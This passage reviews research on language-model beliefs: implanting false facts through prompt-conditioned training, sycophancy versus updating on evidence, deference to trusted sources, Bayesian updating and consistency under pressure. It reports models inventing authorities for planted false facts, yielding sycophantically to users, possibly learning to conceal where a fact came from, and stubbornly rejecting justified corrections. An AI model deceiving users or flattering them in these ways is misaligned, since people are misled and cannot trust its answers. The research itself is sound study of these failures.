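Fine-tuning a model separately for each false fact is expensive, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model, mainly Qwen3 8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. A marked line before each document stated the fact it was about. They then put a new false fact on that line and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

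A response counted as a success only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The trained model used the new facts when debugging code and giving advice, and sometimes invented authorities to support them. But when users pushed back over several turns, it abandoned these facts more readily than models fine-tuned on each one.

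Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. The success rate rose further but became harder to interpret, because the model might have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. They acknowledge this problem and used an internal measure as a check, which decodes the model's middle-layer activations into words and counts how often terms such as "false" and "wrong" appear. When given a false fact, the original model showed many such terms, while the trained models showed hardly any. This makes it less likely that the trained models were hiding a judgement that the fact was false, but it doesn't show that they had formed a judgement of their own.

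### Responding to evidence

The experiments so far mostly measure resistance to pressure. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both this and updating on evidence in four small open models. When a model was right, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When a model was wrong, it received a reference note with relevant evidence, presented either plainly or as something the user thought. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

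| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a note | Wrong answers corrected after the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models change their answers easily under pressure, and Qwen3 comes closest to holding its position. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because a model may hold its right answers more firmly than its wrong ones, but that should have made the Llama models look better than they do.

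Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama 3.1's rate of yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected its mistakes when given plain notes by 53.7 points. The model had become more likely to keep its answers, whether right or wrong, and a conventional test of sycophancy would have shown only an improvement. Training the models both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones helped, but each of the four models still failed to achieve both improvements on at least one set of questions.

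Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in much stronger models. They compared how often a model adopted an answer suggested by a user with how often it adopted one suggested by a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a search tool. For half the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right.

| Model | Followed the user | Followed the trustworthy source |
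|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 leans toward stubbornness. It hardly distinguished between the user and the source, with a gap of only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. A test of sycophancy alone would miss this and make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5, which is pliable. Some of Opus 5's refusals to change its answer may have been justified, since a model that is rightly very sure of an answer should sometimes keep it against an expert. This justification is weaker for the half of the questions that Opus 5 had got wrong.

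The models responded to the apparent strength of evidence, although they had no way to check the descriptions of it they were given. They followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having been more accurate in the past. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. However, a user's report of a search tool's output influenced most of the models nearly as much as the output itself.

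Instructions not to defer to users also reduced deference to credible sources. To find out why, Shapira and colleagues examined two small open models. In each, they identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to giving way to users, and set them to zero. The models then gave way less often and kept most of their other abilities, but they also made fewer justified corrections after hearing from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same, compared with 70 to 85 percent for two searches based on users. In these models, the weights involved in giving way to users partly overlap with those involved in learning from reliable sources.

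A committed believer needs to be able to tell the two situations apart. Someone who just became less responsive to everyone would be no more committed than before.

### How far evidence should move a model

How often a model switches answers is a crude measure, because evidence can rightly change its confidence without changing its answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for their confidence before and after they read various passages. On science questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 92.5 percent without a passage. It rose to 98.6 percent with a passage that supported the right answer and fell, as it should, to 87.5 percent with one that conflicted with it. But a passage about an unrelated question, which should have had no effect, lowered confidence even further, to 86.1 percent.

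Those models are old, but later studies still find problems. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence during a conversation, though models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models evidence over many turns. The larger models accumulated the evidence better, and their estimates occasionally matched the ideal answer. People also depart from Bayes' rule, so failing to follow it exactly doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs. Changing position in response to irrelevant material is a more serious failure, because the model had no reason to change.

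How far a degree of belief should move also depends on how much evidence already supports it. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads 6 times in 10 throws and another has seen 600 heads in 1,000. Both expect heads 60 percent of the time. If the next 10 throws are all heads, the first person's total becomes 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, while the second's becomes 610 out of 1,010, still about 60 percent. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examines this difference between a belief's content and the weight of evidence behind it in models including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Asking a model for its confidence can't reveal the difference, because both people would answer 60 percent.

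### Staying consistent through a conversation

A model may also change its position when nobody has challenged it, because the conversation has become longer. This is hard to study with ordinary questions, since a model may contradict itself only because it has made a mistake. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable. It tests whether the model keeps its choice after the text has grown longer.

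Larger models were not consistently better at holding a position under pressure. Further training on code and mathematics helped, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that a model can keep the same underlying belief while its written reasoning becomes less consistent, and vice versa.

Pressure can also weaken some statements about a subject while strengthening others. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a Llama model faced five turns of increasingly sceptical remarks about climate science, the last of them openly conspiratorial. Its statements of established facts became weaker, while its corrections of well-known myths became firmer. It is more likely that the model had learned to recognise certain myths and respond to them firmly than that it was defending a connected view of the climate. With a connected view, both kinds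 of statement should have shifted in the same direction, because the facts are the grounds for rejecting the myths.

The same could be true of the models that refused to say that the Earth is flat. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out training aimed at particular claims, and a flat Earth and a faked Moon landing are among the most famous conspiracy theories. Researchers could check by applying the same pressure to facts that no conspiracy theory denies, such as that Lake Geneva contains fresh water. If a model defended the Moon landing but gave in about Lake Geneva, it would have learned to resist particular arguments without learning why it should resist them.
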